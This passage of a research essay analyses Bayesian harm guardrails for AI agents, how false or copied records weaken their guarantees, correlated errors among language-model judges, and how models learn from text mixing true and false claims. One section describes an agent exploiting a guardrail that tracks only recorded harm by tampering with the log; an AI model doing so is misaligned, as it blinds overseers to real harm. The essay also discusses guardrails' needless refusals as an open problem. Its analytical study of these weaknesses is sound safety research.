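$$\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1}] = \sum_{z} P_{i^*}(z)\,\frac{\sum_j P(j)\,P_j(z)}{P(i^*)\,P_{i^*}(z)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{P(i^*)}\sum_j P(j)\sum_z P_j(z) = \frac{1}{P(i^*)} = W_t$$

The first $P_{i^*}(z)$ is the actual probability of seeing $z$, and the second is the probability the true theory assigns to $z$. They cancel because they are equal, and this is the only step where the proof uses the assumption that the true theory generated the data.

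A positive quantity that never increases on average is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, the probability that a supermartingale ever reaches a level $\lambda$ is at most its starting value divided by $\lambda$. For example, a gambler who brings $100 to a fair casino has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $2,000. In the same way, a true theory with a prior of 0.01 starts at $W = 100$ and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $W = 2{,}000$, which corresponds to a posterior of 0.0005. This posterior is the floor $\delta P(i^*)$ for $\delta = 0.05$. If $\alpha$ is below the floor, the true theory stays in the set as long as its posterior stays above the floor, so the highest harm estimate in the set cannot be below the true one.

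Without further assumptions, nobody can raise the floor much. The paper shows this with two theories, a true one that gives a particular first observation a probability of $\delta$ and a rival that gives it a probability of 1. Both assign the same probabilities to all later observations. If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and $\delta = 0.05$, there is a 5% chance that its posterior probability drops to 0.000505 after one observation and stays there forever.

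### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game simple enough to compute posteriors exactly. In each episode, an agent chose among 10 actions for up to 25 steps. Each action had 10 known yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of 10 zeros and ones determined which features raised an action's average reward. The agent began with equal probability on all 1,024 possible lists and updated after each noisy reward. Any reward above a threshold caused an explosion, which counted as a death and ended the episode. An agent seeking high rewards therefore had an incentive to choose dangerous actions.

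The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail. They compared the two cautious guardrails with one that used the posterior predictive probability and a "cheating" one that used the true theory. At strict limits, the posterior predictive guardrail had no deaths and the cheating guardrail had almost none. At a limit of 10% per action, even the cheating guardrail had many deaths, since taking 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk gives a 93% chance of dying.

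The performance of the guardrail from Proposition 4.5 depended heavily on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and deaths were frequent. When $\alpha$ was near 0, it blocked almost every action, so both deaths and rewards were low. At intermediate values, it performed much like the posterior predictive guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The game violated the assumptions of the guardrail for independent data, which was about as cautious as the Proposition 4.5 guardrail with a very low $\alpha$.

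Since each list has a prior of 1/1,024, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the proposition guarantees nothing. In a separate run with no guardrail and random actions, at higher values of $\alpha$ the estimates exceeded the true probability of harm much more often than the proposition guarantees. But at high $\alpha$, the estimates were usually too low for actions with a true harm probability of 50%, and most of the overestimates were for safer actions.

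The experiment supports the mathematics and shows how much can be lost through caution. It did not test slanted data, because the true list was always among the 1,024 and always generated the rewards.

### False records and the guarantee

Suppose the pipe is corroded and the theory that says so has a prior of 0.01. The guardrail uses $\delta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.0004$, just below the floor of 0.0005. Under all its theories, inspectors are honest, always pass a pipe that isn't corroded, and miss corrosion half the time. The odds against the true theory start at 99 to 1, and each clean report doubles them.

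| Clean reports | Odds against corrosion | Posterior of corrosion | Guardrail's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1,584 to 1 | 0.00063 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 3,168 to 1 | 0.00032 | 0.01 |

After the fifth report, the theory that the pipe is corroded drops out of the set and the guardrail allows the higher pressure. With honest inspectors, five clean reports in a row on a corroded pipe would have a probability of 1/32, about 3%, which is within the 5% the guarantee allows. But if a contractor files clean reports without looking at the pipe, five in a row are certain. The cancellation in the proof then fails, because the true theory gives each clean report a probability of 0.5 and the actual probability is 1.

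One could instead define the true theory as the one that describes both the pipe and the contractor. That theory did generate the reports, but it isn't among the guardrail's theories. Under either definition, one of the proposition's conditions fails.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an undated online critique, argues that if the true theory is missing, the guarantee fails and no weaker one replaces it. The critique also argues that the approach is circular, because checking that a system's theories model the world well enough is much of the safety problem that the guarantee was meant to solve. The first point is correct for Proposition 4.5. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, their convergence result still holds with the theories closest to the data in place of the true one. With a slanted corpus, however, the closest theory may be the one that the slant favours,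 and the guardrail would then use a false theory to decide what to be cautious about.

The circularity is a matter of degree. A broad enough set of theories, such as all those a computer program can express, plausibly includes the true one. But under a prior that halves with each bit, a theory 1,000 bits long starts with a probability of about $10^{-301}$, and $\alpha$ has to be lower still. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), who introduced the rule for choosing which theories to keep in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, suggest collecting data first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. This could make the true theory's starting probability quite large, but those first data must be free of the slant.

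### Harm that occurred and harm that someone recorded

Bengio and colleagues describe a case in which the records of harm go wrong. Under one theory, $H_t = 1$ means that harm has occurred, while under the other it means that harm is recorded as having occurred. The theories otherwise make the same predictions, so while the recording process works, they are observationally equivalent and the evidence never favours the theory about actual harm.

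If recording fails, the evidence starts to favour the wrong theory. Suppose the theory about actual harm gave a 99% chance that a pipe would burst on a certain night, and the pipe did burst, but the log shows nothing. This theory gave the missing entry a probability of only 1%. If the theory about recorded harm predicted the omission with near-certainty, the odds shift about a hundredfold in its favour. A guardrail that adopts this theory will allow a harmful action as long as the harm is not recorded, and an agent could exploit this by interfering with the log.

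With a low enough $\alpha$, the cautious rule will very probably keep both theories in the set until the first recording failure. If tampering with the records also counts as harm under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But this protects only records that are still accurate when the guardrail starts operating. If a historical corpus contains decades of company reports that left out accidents, the theory about actual harm may have dropped out of the set before the agent proposed its first action.

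MacDermott (2024), one of the paper's authors, wrote a post also titled *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent?* In it, MacDermott expects readers to object that the hard part is getting a Bayesian oracle and honest estimates of harm, and agrees. The post describes the goal as a safety case that includes proofs, which is less ambitious than a formal proof of safety.

### Lower thresholds and broader theories

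Lowering $\alpha$ keeps a true theory in the set for longer, but relatively few additional false records can still remove it. If $\alpha$ is a thousand times lower, at 0.0000004, the contractor needs 15 clean reports instead of 5. Cohen and colleagues used $\alpha = 10^{-14}$ in a simulation, and even then 40 reports would be enough. The number required grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, and a corpus can easily contain 40 false statements about one subject.

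Adding theories about the recording process works better. Suppose the guardrail also includes the theory that the pipe is corroded and the contractor always files clean reports, with a prior of 0.001 taken from the theory that the pipe is sound. The new theory predicts each clean report with certainty, so its posterior stays near 0.001 however many arrive. It therefore remains in the set and the guardrail's estimate stays at 0.3, while the posterior predictive probability of a burst would fall to about 0.002. The worst-case rule has an advantage with slanted data because a theory can block an action as long as its posterior stays above the threshold, even if another theory is much more probable.

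The drawback is needless refusals. The guardrail will refuse to raise the pressure in every pipe of this kind that the contractor has passed, including the sound ones, and further reports from the same contractor will never change that. Under a prior that halves with each bit, setting $\alpha = 0.0004$ keeps suspicious theories that need up to 11 more bits than a simpler theory that fits equally well. Lowering $\alpha$ a thousandfold raises the limit to 21 bits. Each extra bit admits more theories about hidden harm, some true and many baseless, and any one of them is enough to block an action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems and ask whether its effect on an agent can be limited. In their 2026 argument for Scientist AI, they compare the predicted harm from acting with the predicted harm from abstaining, which at least avoids refusals when doing nothing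 is as dangerous.

Choosing $\alpha$ is also difficult because the condition involves the prior of the unknown true theory. Cohen and colleagues say they have no general guidance on estimating this prior. They call this lack of guidance and the requirement that the true theory be in the set the main weaknesses of their results.

Their system imitates a human demonstrator and asks for help when the theories in its set make different predictions about what the demonstrator would do. Their upper limit on how often it asks grows with $1/\alpha^3$, so making $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller makes the limit a billion times larger. The system can ask far less often than the limit allows. In their simulation, it chose restaurants for a travel agency's clients and considered about half a million theories of the demonstrator's choices. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client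 left. However, the set included the true theory, and the demonstrator never gave a false answer.

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 online discussion of that paper, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the number of questions could grow in proportion to 1 over the true theory's prior. Suppose there are a million equally probable theories and one is true. At one unknown decision, all the false theories lead to the same catastrophic mistake. At every other decision, a different false theory differs from the rest. The system can't rule out that the theory that differs is the true one, so it has to ask about a million times.

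Michael Cohen called this situation preposterous in practice, since most false theories would make mistakes early and drop out. Vanessa Kosoy sketched a method whose overhead depends mainly on how much prior probability malicious theories have relative to the true one. Christiano accepted this for a human who chooses deterministically, but thought the ratio could well be 2<sup>100</sup> or more. A similar ratio matters for corpora, because if theories of successful deception have far more total prior probability than the true account, a guardrail cautious enough to keep the true account will also raise many false alarms.

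### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Several related designs limit how much performance an agent loses to caution by letting someone else decide. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that plans for the worst case among theories covering, say, 95% of its posterior. It hands control to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do considerably better. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often, again assuming that the true theory is in the set.

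*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses familiarity instead of a posterior. Its agent acts alone when a situation resembles ones it has already asked about, and otherwise asks a mentor. According to the paper, a learner in the real world can observe whether a catastrophe occurred but never how probable it was, and this also applies to the guardrail. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and has the agent abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. Abstaining in this way offers little protection against slanted records, because a pipe with hundreds of false inspection reports would look very familiar.

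*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) comes closest to a guarantee that holds even when the records are false. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a huge loss. After a long run of good rewards, it expects them to continue in familiar conditions but also expects that something unprecedented might bring the loss. When its expected reward drops too low, a trusted mentor takes over. If the possible loss is large enough, the agent's own policy will never be the first to cause any event that a short program can detect. Each extra bit in that program doubles the loss required.

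Ebtekar and Cohen assume that the true environment has some prior probability, but only to show that the agent performs well and seldom needs the mentor. The safety proof relies on the breadth of the prior and holds for any history, so it doesn't require the true theory to keep a high posterior. However, the program that detects the event can read only the agent's own history of actions, observations and rewards, so the proof doesn't cover harms that leave no trace in that history. The agent also avoids harmless novelties, including results better than its mentors could achieve, and no computer can run it in its exact form.

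## Copied and inherited errors counted as independent evidence

In the pipe example, five reports from one contractor outweighed the true theory because the guardrail counted them as five separate inspections. The learner that read fourteen records of one clerk's typing mistake overcounted in the same way. The amount of evidence in a set of records depends on how their errors are correlated, and even a weak correlation can remove most of it.

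### Effective sample size

Suppose $n$ people measure the same length. Each measurement has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of $\rho$, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The average of all the measurements then has an error variance of $\sigma^2(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$. An average of $m$ measurements with unrelated errors has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent measurements that would be equally precise:

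$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.1 between reports, 1,000 reports are worth about 10 independent ones. Another thousand would add less than 0.05 of an independent report, because no number of reports can be worth more than $1/\rho$ independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation. A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in a few dozen records, yet it makes 1,000 reports worth only 91 independent ones.

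In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived such limits for sources with normally distributed errors and described the upper limits on precision as "remarkably low".

### Ten sources that agree

Suppose that ten sources all assert a claim and each is right 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio for the claim is 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, if the sources are independent, but only 4 if nine of them copied the tenth.

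A learner seldom knows which of these is the case. Suppose it gives a 10% probability to all ten being copies of one original and 90% to their being independent. It then has to average over the two possibilities before dividing:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8^{10} + 0.1 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.2^{10} + 0.1 \times 0.2} \approx \frac{0.177}{0.020} \approx 8.8$$

The ratio falls from a million to 8.8 because copying raises the denominator, the probability that all ten sources would assert the claim if it were false. That probability is about one in ten million for independent sources and one in five for copies of one original. If the claim is false, copying is almost the only way to get this much agreement. The learner would have to put the probability of copying below about one in two million to keep the ratio above half a million.

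| Agreeing sources | Ratio if independent | Ratio if all are copies | Ratio with a 10% chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 256 | 4 | 20.9 |
| 10 | 1.0 million | 4 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 4 | 4.5 |

Beyond four sources, each additional one that agrees weakens the case for the claim, because a long run of agreement is evidence of copying. Sources that are right 80% of the time should sometimes disagree. If the learner starts with even odds on the claim and a 10% probability of copying, ten agreeing sources raise the probability of copying to 51%.

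The effective sample size would miss most of this. The errors in the example have a correlation of exactly 0.1, so the ten sources are equivalent under the formula to 5.3 independent ones, which would give a likelihood ratio of about 1,500. The formula describes the precision of an average. It uses only the correlation between pairs of sources, so it doesn't reflect that copying, when it happens here, affects all ten at once.

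### Majority votes and shared evidence

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time in a group of three and 99% in a group of eleven.

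Secret ballots do not make votes independent in the sense the theorem requires, because voters who never communicate still share witnesses, concepts and methods, and these common causes usually make their errors coincide (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) prove that as a jury with shared evidence grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If a thousand careful historians date the bridge from a register that is wrong 10% of the time, their majority will be wrong about 10% of the time. Even an unlimited number of jurors may be unable to establish guilt, depending on how much doubt the court tolerates.

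Votes may be independent once their common causes are fixed, but the theorem still does not apply in misleading circumstances, where the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose sources are right 90% of the time on four topics out of five, but only 10% of the time on the fifth, where a convincing forgery is in circulation. A single source is right 74% of the time overall. The majority of a very large number of sources is right about 80% of the time, because it is nearly always right on the four topics and nearly always wrong on the fifth.

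A majority can be right even when some voters copy a mistaken leader. In a model described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. If voters who judge alone are right 80% of the time and 30% of voters copy a mistaken leader, 56% of the votes are correct. If more than 37.5% copy the leader, the majority is wrong.

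### Errors that scientists inherited

In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old published values of physical constants with the best modern ones. *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a chapter from the US Climate Change Science Program, reproduces their chart for the speed of light. For about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the error bar on the recommended value did not include today's value, even though such error bars are meant to account for every source of uncertainty. The recommended values of Planck's constant, Avogadro's number, and the electron's charge and mass had similar problems.

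An error bar of one standard deviation should miss the true value about a third of the time, so a single miss would mean little. Successive recommendations reuse many of the same measurements, so 25 years of misses are not 25 separate failures. Errors also passed from one constant to another. Robert Millikan's value for the electron's charge was too low because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air, and physicists who calculated Avogadro's number from his value inherited the error. But inherited errors may not explain all the misses. CCSP presents the constants as a case of overconfidence, and notes that in laboratory studies the truth fell outside people's 98% ranges 5% to 50% of the time.

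Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a medical claim through 242 papers and 675 citations. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, is produced in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Four influential papers reported experimental data supporting it. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them. The four supportive papers nevertheless received 94% of the citations to these ten papers.

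Review articles also helped spread the claim. Four reviews by one research group, none with new data, lay on 95% of the citation chains connecting papers in the network. One paper had suggested only that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes", but a later paper cited it as showing that the deposits came first. When Greenberg simulated a network in which papers that made the main claim also cited the contrary evidence, five of the six neglected papers became authorities. This shows that the literature's near-unanimity came from citation habits, though it does not prove the claim false. A learner that counted each supportive paper as a separate observation would have treated one laboratory's output as the findings of a whole field.

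Publication bias can produce the same false agreement without any copying. Suppose 200 laboratories test a useless drug with a method that has a 5% chance of showing a false benefit and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. About ten will report a benefit. If journals publish only those ten, a reader who assumes no other trials were run will multiply the odds that the drug works by 16 for each, or by about a trillion in total. The ten trials were honestly run and independent, so a search for copying would find nothing. To see the mistake, the reader would need to know about the other 190 trials, because a drug that worked would have produced about 160 positive results.

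Readers can also be selective about which studies they pass on. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* describes a lecturer who used to cite three twin studies that found a strong genetic component in children's language disorders. For a year or two, the lecturer left out a fourth study with very different results, despite knowing it well and having worked with its authors.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

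People who check one language model's answer against another's are also assuming that the models' errors are independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

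In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Part of this agreement arises because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, which would produce some agreement even between models that had learned separately, but that doesn't make the agreement better evidence. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

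Several researchers have applied the effective sample size to panels of models that judge text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Across three data sets, the panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below what independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have achieved. On one data set, when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors had been independent. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when given the correct answers.

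Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Panels can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling online products, a panel of 21 judge configurations did better than any of its members. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That gap may overstate the difference between models and people, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and some sets of questions have more surprises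 than others.

| Models | Number | Average error correlation | Effective number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Judges of product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | *SynthAVE* |
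| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as forecasters | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* |

None of these studies establishes how much of the correlation comes from shared training text. Kim and colleagues found more correlation between models from the same company or with the same architecture. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each item was for weaker models, and the correlation among leading models hardly changed. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

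### Model-written text in later corpora

These shared errors can enter the training data of the next generation of models. Developers already use model judges' verdicts as a training signal, and the web text they collect includes model-written pages.

In the corpus described earlier, 70% of the sentences that give a date for the bridge give the wrong year, 1932. A model trained on that corpus that always writes its most probable answer will give 1932 every time. If such models write half of the relevant sentences in the next corpus, the wrong share rises to 85%, and after another round to 92.5%. A model that varied its answers in proportion to its probabilities would leave the share at 70%, but the corpus would still grow, and a learner that treated every sentence as a new observation would become more certain of 1932. In neither case do the added sentences contain new evidence about the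 bridge. Collecting text from competing companies' models would help only to the extent that their errors differ.

AI models can introduce errors even into transcriptions of old documents. Talkie, a language model with 13 billion parameters, was trained on 260 billion tokens of historical English text, nearly all of it transcribed by software from scanned pages. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Talkie's builders used conventional text-recognition software because modern AI models can insert present-day facts into the text.

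### Models trained on text from before a cutoff year

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained talkie only on text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a similar model with 7 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a family called Ranke-4B with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Builders train these models from scratch because modern models cannot reliably avoid using later knowledge. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model, cites work by Underwood and colleagues arguing that neither prompting nor fine-tuning removes anachronisms.

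A corpus with a cutoff contains the errors that its authors shared and none of the later corrections. In 1923, the zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes. Textbooks repeated the figure, and other researchers who counted for themselves also reported 48, until a better technique gave the correct number, 46, in 1956. A model with a 1946 cutoff could be trained on every biology book available and become more and more confident in 48. The books have different authors and wording, but their errors have a common cause, as the jurors' errors do when the jurors share misleading evidence.

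So far, the evidence about such beliefs in these models is mostly anecdotal. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* describes talkie as amazingly well-read but full of bad ideas from its period. In a formal test, Levine and colleagues found that talkie assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after its cutoff, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,344 events to test their model's knowledge and whether it stayed within its cutoff. These formal tests measure gaps in a model's knowledge, but not its confidence in mistaken beliefs.

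Comparing models with different training cutoffs could show when a belief entered or left the written record. No such comparison is possible yet for current errors, because the text that will correct them has not been written.

### What removing duplicates fixes

Developers routinely remove repeated text from a corpus before training. The simplest programs delete exact copies. Others split each document into short overlapping runs of words and delete a document that shares most of its runs with another. This prevents one much-reprinted article from counting hundreds of times, and it doesn't require judging whether the article is true.

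Such programs miss paraphrases. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "Traffic first crossed the river in 1932" share no three-word run. Suppose eight of the twelve guidebooks reprinted the encyclopedia's entry word for word and four rewrote it. Removing the eight still leaves six records of the clerk's mistake. A learner that treats every record as independent gives the true year a probability of about one in 6 trillion with all fourteen records, and about one in 133,000 with the remaining six. The correct probability is 4/13 in both cases, because only the register was evidence.

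Removing duplicates can also discard real evidence. Suppose 90 witnesses independently wrote the same short sentence giving the year as 1931, and ten false pages each gave 1932 in different words. A program that compared single sentences would keep one record for 1931 and ten for 1932. Programs that compare whole documents or long passages mostly avoid this, but they catch fewer copied claims. A campaign that uses a language model to reword its pages benefits under either method.

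More sophisticated algorithms look for copying in the pattern of sources' mistakes, which can expose a paraphrase. Shared assumptions are harder to find because they can lead sources to the same error without any copying. The four influential papers on β amyloid relied on reagents that could not reliably distinguish the protein from its precursor. Ten laboratories using the same reagents could have studied different patients and written original papers, and all made the same mistake.

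## What language models learn from text that mixes true and false claims

What a language model learns from papers that contain mistakes depends partly on whether the mistakes are shared or scattered. Careless laboratories with no reagents in common, for example, would probably make different mistakes. Coherent errors are false statements that agree with one another, as if one wrong rule had produced them. In controlled experiments with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, small models slightly favoured the right answers when the errors were random, but almost never favoured them when the errors were coherent.

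### Random errors and coherent errors

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version of the corpus and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other.

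The expression 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. Random errors might lead to 2x + 11 here and an unrelated mistake in the next problem, whereas a false rule of multiplying only the first term in a bracket leads to 2x + 5 here and the same kind of mistake in every similar problem.

Researchers usually measure a model's preference with a paired test. They compare the probabilities the model gives to the correct solution and to one wrong solution, and count how often the correct one gets the higher probability. Krestnikov's largest original models, with 86 million parameters, preferred the correct solution to a random error in 87% of pairs.

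The paired test exaggerates this preference. Suppose half the records about the bridge give 1931, and the rest are spread evenly over ten wrong years. A model that matches the corpus gives 1931 a probability of 0.5 and each wrong year 0.05. It prefers 1931 in every paired comparison, even though half its probability is on wrong years. If all the wrong records gave 1932 instead, the model would give the two years equal probability.

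Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of every wrong solution the error generator could have produced, an average of 12 per problem, and calculated the correct solution's share of the total. A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

| Parameters | Paired test, random errors | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, coherent errors | Correct share, coherent errors of equal length |
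|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against random errors was 9 points above chance, whereas the paired test had suggested 37. The share was 59.4% at the same size on a second corpus, in which each problem appeared with only one solution, either right or wrong. Against coherent errors, the share was below 50% at every model size on the main corpus. Most of this shortfall arose because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to receive more probability. An earlier draft of the paper attributed the shortfall to the simplicity of the false rules, an explanation Krestnikov now calls wrong.

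The smaller models' low correct shares for random errors don't mean that those models preferred errors, because a very small model gives some probability to solutions it has never seen. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no wrong answers, the correct share should have been 100%, but it was 64% at 3.5 million parameters and 99.7% at 86 million. This leakage could also hide a slight preference for correct answers. On the second corpus, the preference appeared from 12 million parameters upwards.

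Krestnikov later repeated the comparison using models with a newer architecture and 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct share was 54% to 57% against random errors and 49% to 51% against coherent ones.

Log loss rewards a model for matching the frequencies in the text, which would produce a 50% share against both coherent and random errors. This explains the result with coherent errors, but not the extra nine points against random errors.

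Users would notice a bigger difference than nine points. A model that always writes its most probable answer will give the right year for the bridge when the wrong years are scattered, because no single wrong year is nearly as probable as 1931. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models solve 500 new problems by writing their most probable answers, those trained on random errors got 52.8% right and those trained on coherent errors got 35.5%.

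### Compression and predictability

The paper's title refers to a possible explanation based on compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because predictable text takes fewer bits to store. A compressor can store all the correct solutions as one short set of rules and a coherent set of false solutions as another. Random slips follow no rule, so the compressor must record each one separately. If each problem has 12 equally likely slips, recording which one occurred takes about 3.6 bits per problem, or about 18,000 bits for 5,000 problems.

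If training favours short descriptions, it should favour correct answers over random errors, but not over falsehoods that are equally easy to compress. Neither of the two experiments Krestnikov designed to confirm this mechanism did so.

In the first, the wrong answers followed several false rules, with one chosen at random for each problem. Each added rule makes the errors harder to compress, so the preference for correct answers should grow. It seemed to grow sharply on the paired test, but the correct answers' share of the total probability did not increase.

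| False rules | Paired test | Correct share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

The first version of the paper relied mainly on the jump from one rule to two. Krestnikov has withdrawn that argument because splitting the same false probability between two wrong answers is enough to produce the jump. The later decline in the correct share isn't evidence of a growing preference for errors either, because these were the smallest models, and adding up more wrong answers also adds up more of their leakage.

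The second experiment used one false rule, which added an offset to a product. The offset was taken from a table with 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. A longer table takes more bits to describe, so if compression were the cause, the preference for correct answers should again have grown with table length. At 86 million parameters, the correct share instead fell from 55.6% with one entry to between 51% and 53% with the longer tables. Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments and does not claim to have measured it as a cause.

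A third experiment suggests that the important factor is whether the model can predict the error from the problem. The false answers again came from a table of ten offsets. When the last digit of one number in the problem determined the offset, the models could learn the pattern, and the share of correct answers fell to 43% to 45%. The share was 48% to 49% when the offset depended on two or three digits, and 53% to 57% when the models couldn't learn which error would appear.

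This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the corpora contained different problems, so some may have been harder to learn than others. Second, the correct answer remained more probable than the specific false answer in the corpus, with 64% to 72% of their combined probability. The correct answer's overall share was low because some probability went to other wrong answers, so it may reflect lower confidence in general rather than a move towards the falsehood.

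Making an error consistent did not always remove the correct answer's advantage. In the second experiment, the one-entry table amounts to a single consistent error, yet the correct answer had an advantage at every model size. The error affected only the first multiplication, and the rest of the working was correct. Krestnikov did not measure what caused this exception. In another experiment, adding steps that checked answers across different kinds of task raised performance on the paired test from 47% to 71% in the smallest models and from 51% to 60.5% in the largest. A falsehood may therefore be easier to reject when it conflicts with other text, although Krestnikov did not measure the correct share in that experiment.

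### Unequal numbers and ordinary text

Outside experiments, a false claim is rarely exactly as common as the true one. When coherent errors made up 60% of Krestnikov's corpus, the smallest models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs. When errors made up 80%, they preferred it in 90%. The usual flaw of the paired test does not affect these figures, because each problem had only one false answer.

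Random errors misled the models much less, even in large numbers. With four random errors for each correct solution, a model that matched frequencies would give the correct one a 20% share. The 86-million-parameter models gave it 36%, or 31% when Krestnikov considered only answers of equal length.

Krestnikov also altered 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. One version replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original version of a new paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. With random replacements, they preferred the original in about 70% of pairs, but that figure is hard to interpret because a typical paragraph had eight replaced names and very many possible false versions.

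All these models started untrained. Developers often continue training a model that has already learned the truth, and Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested this case in *Layer of Truth*. They further trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on true and false answers to 52 factual questions, such as what the capital of France is. The statements imitated news stories, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and other kinds of writing.

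| False share of the new text | Questions on which the model gave the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55%, and about 64% in the largest model |

When the text contained equal amounts of true and false claims, the models still gave the false answer less than half the time. Their exposure to the true answers in earlier training is a likely reason. That exposure did not protect them for long when the text was entirely false. Their answers visibly shifted after about 100,000 tokens of further training, often in a sudden jump after a long period without change. False answers replaced correct ones, while the share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25% to 35%.

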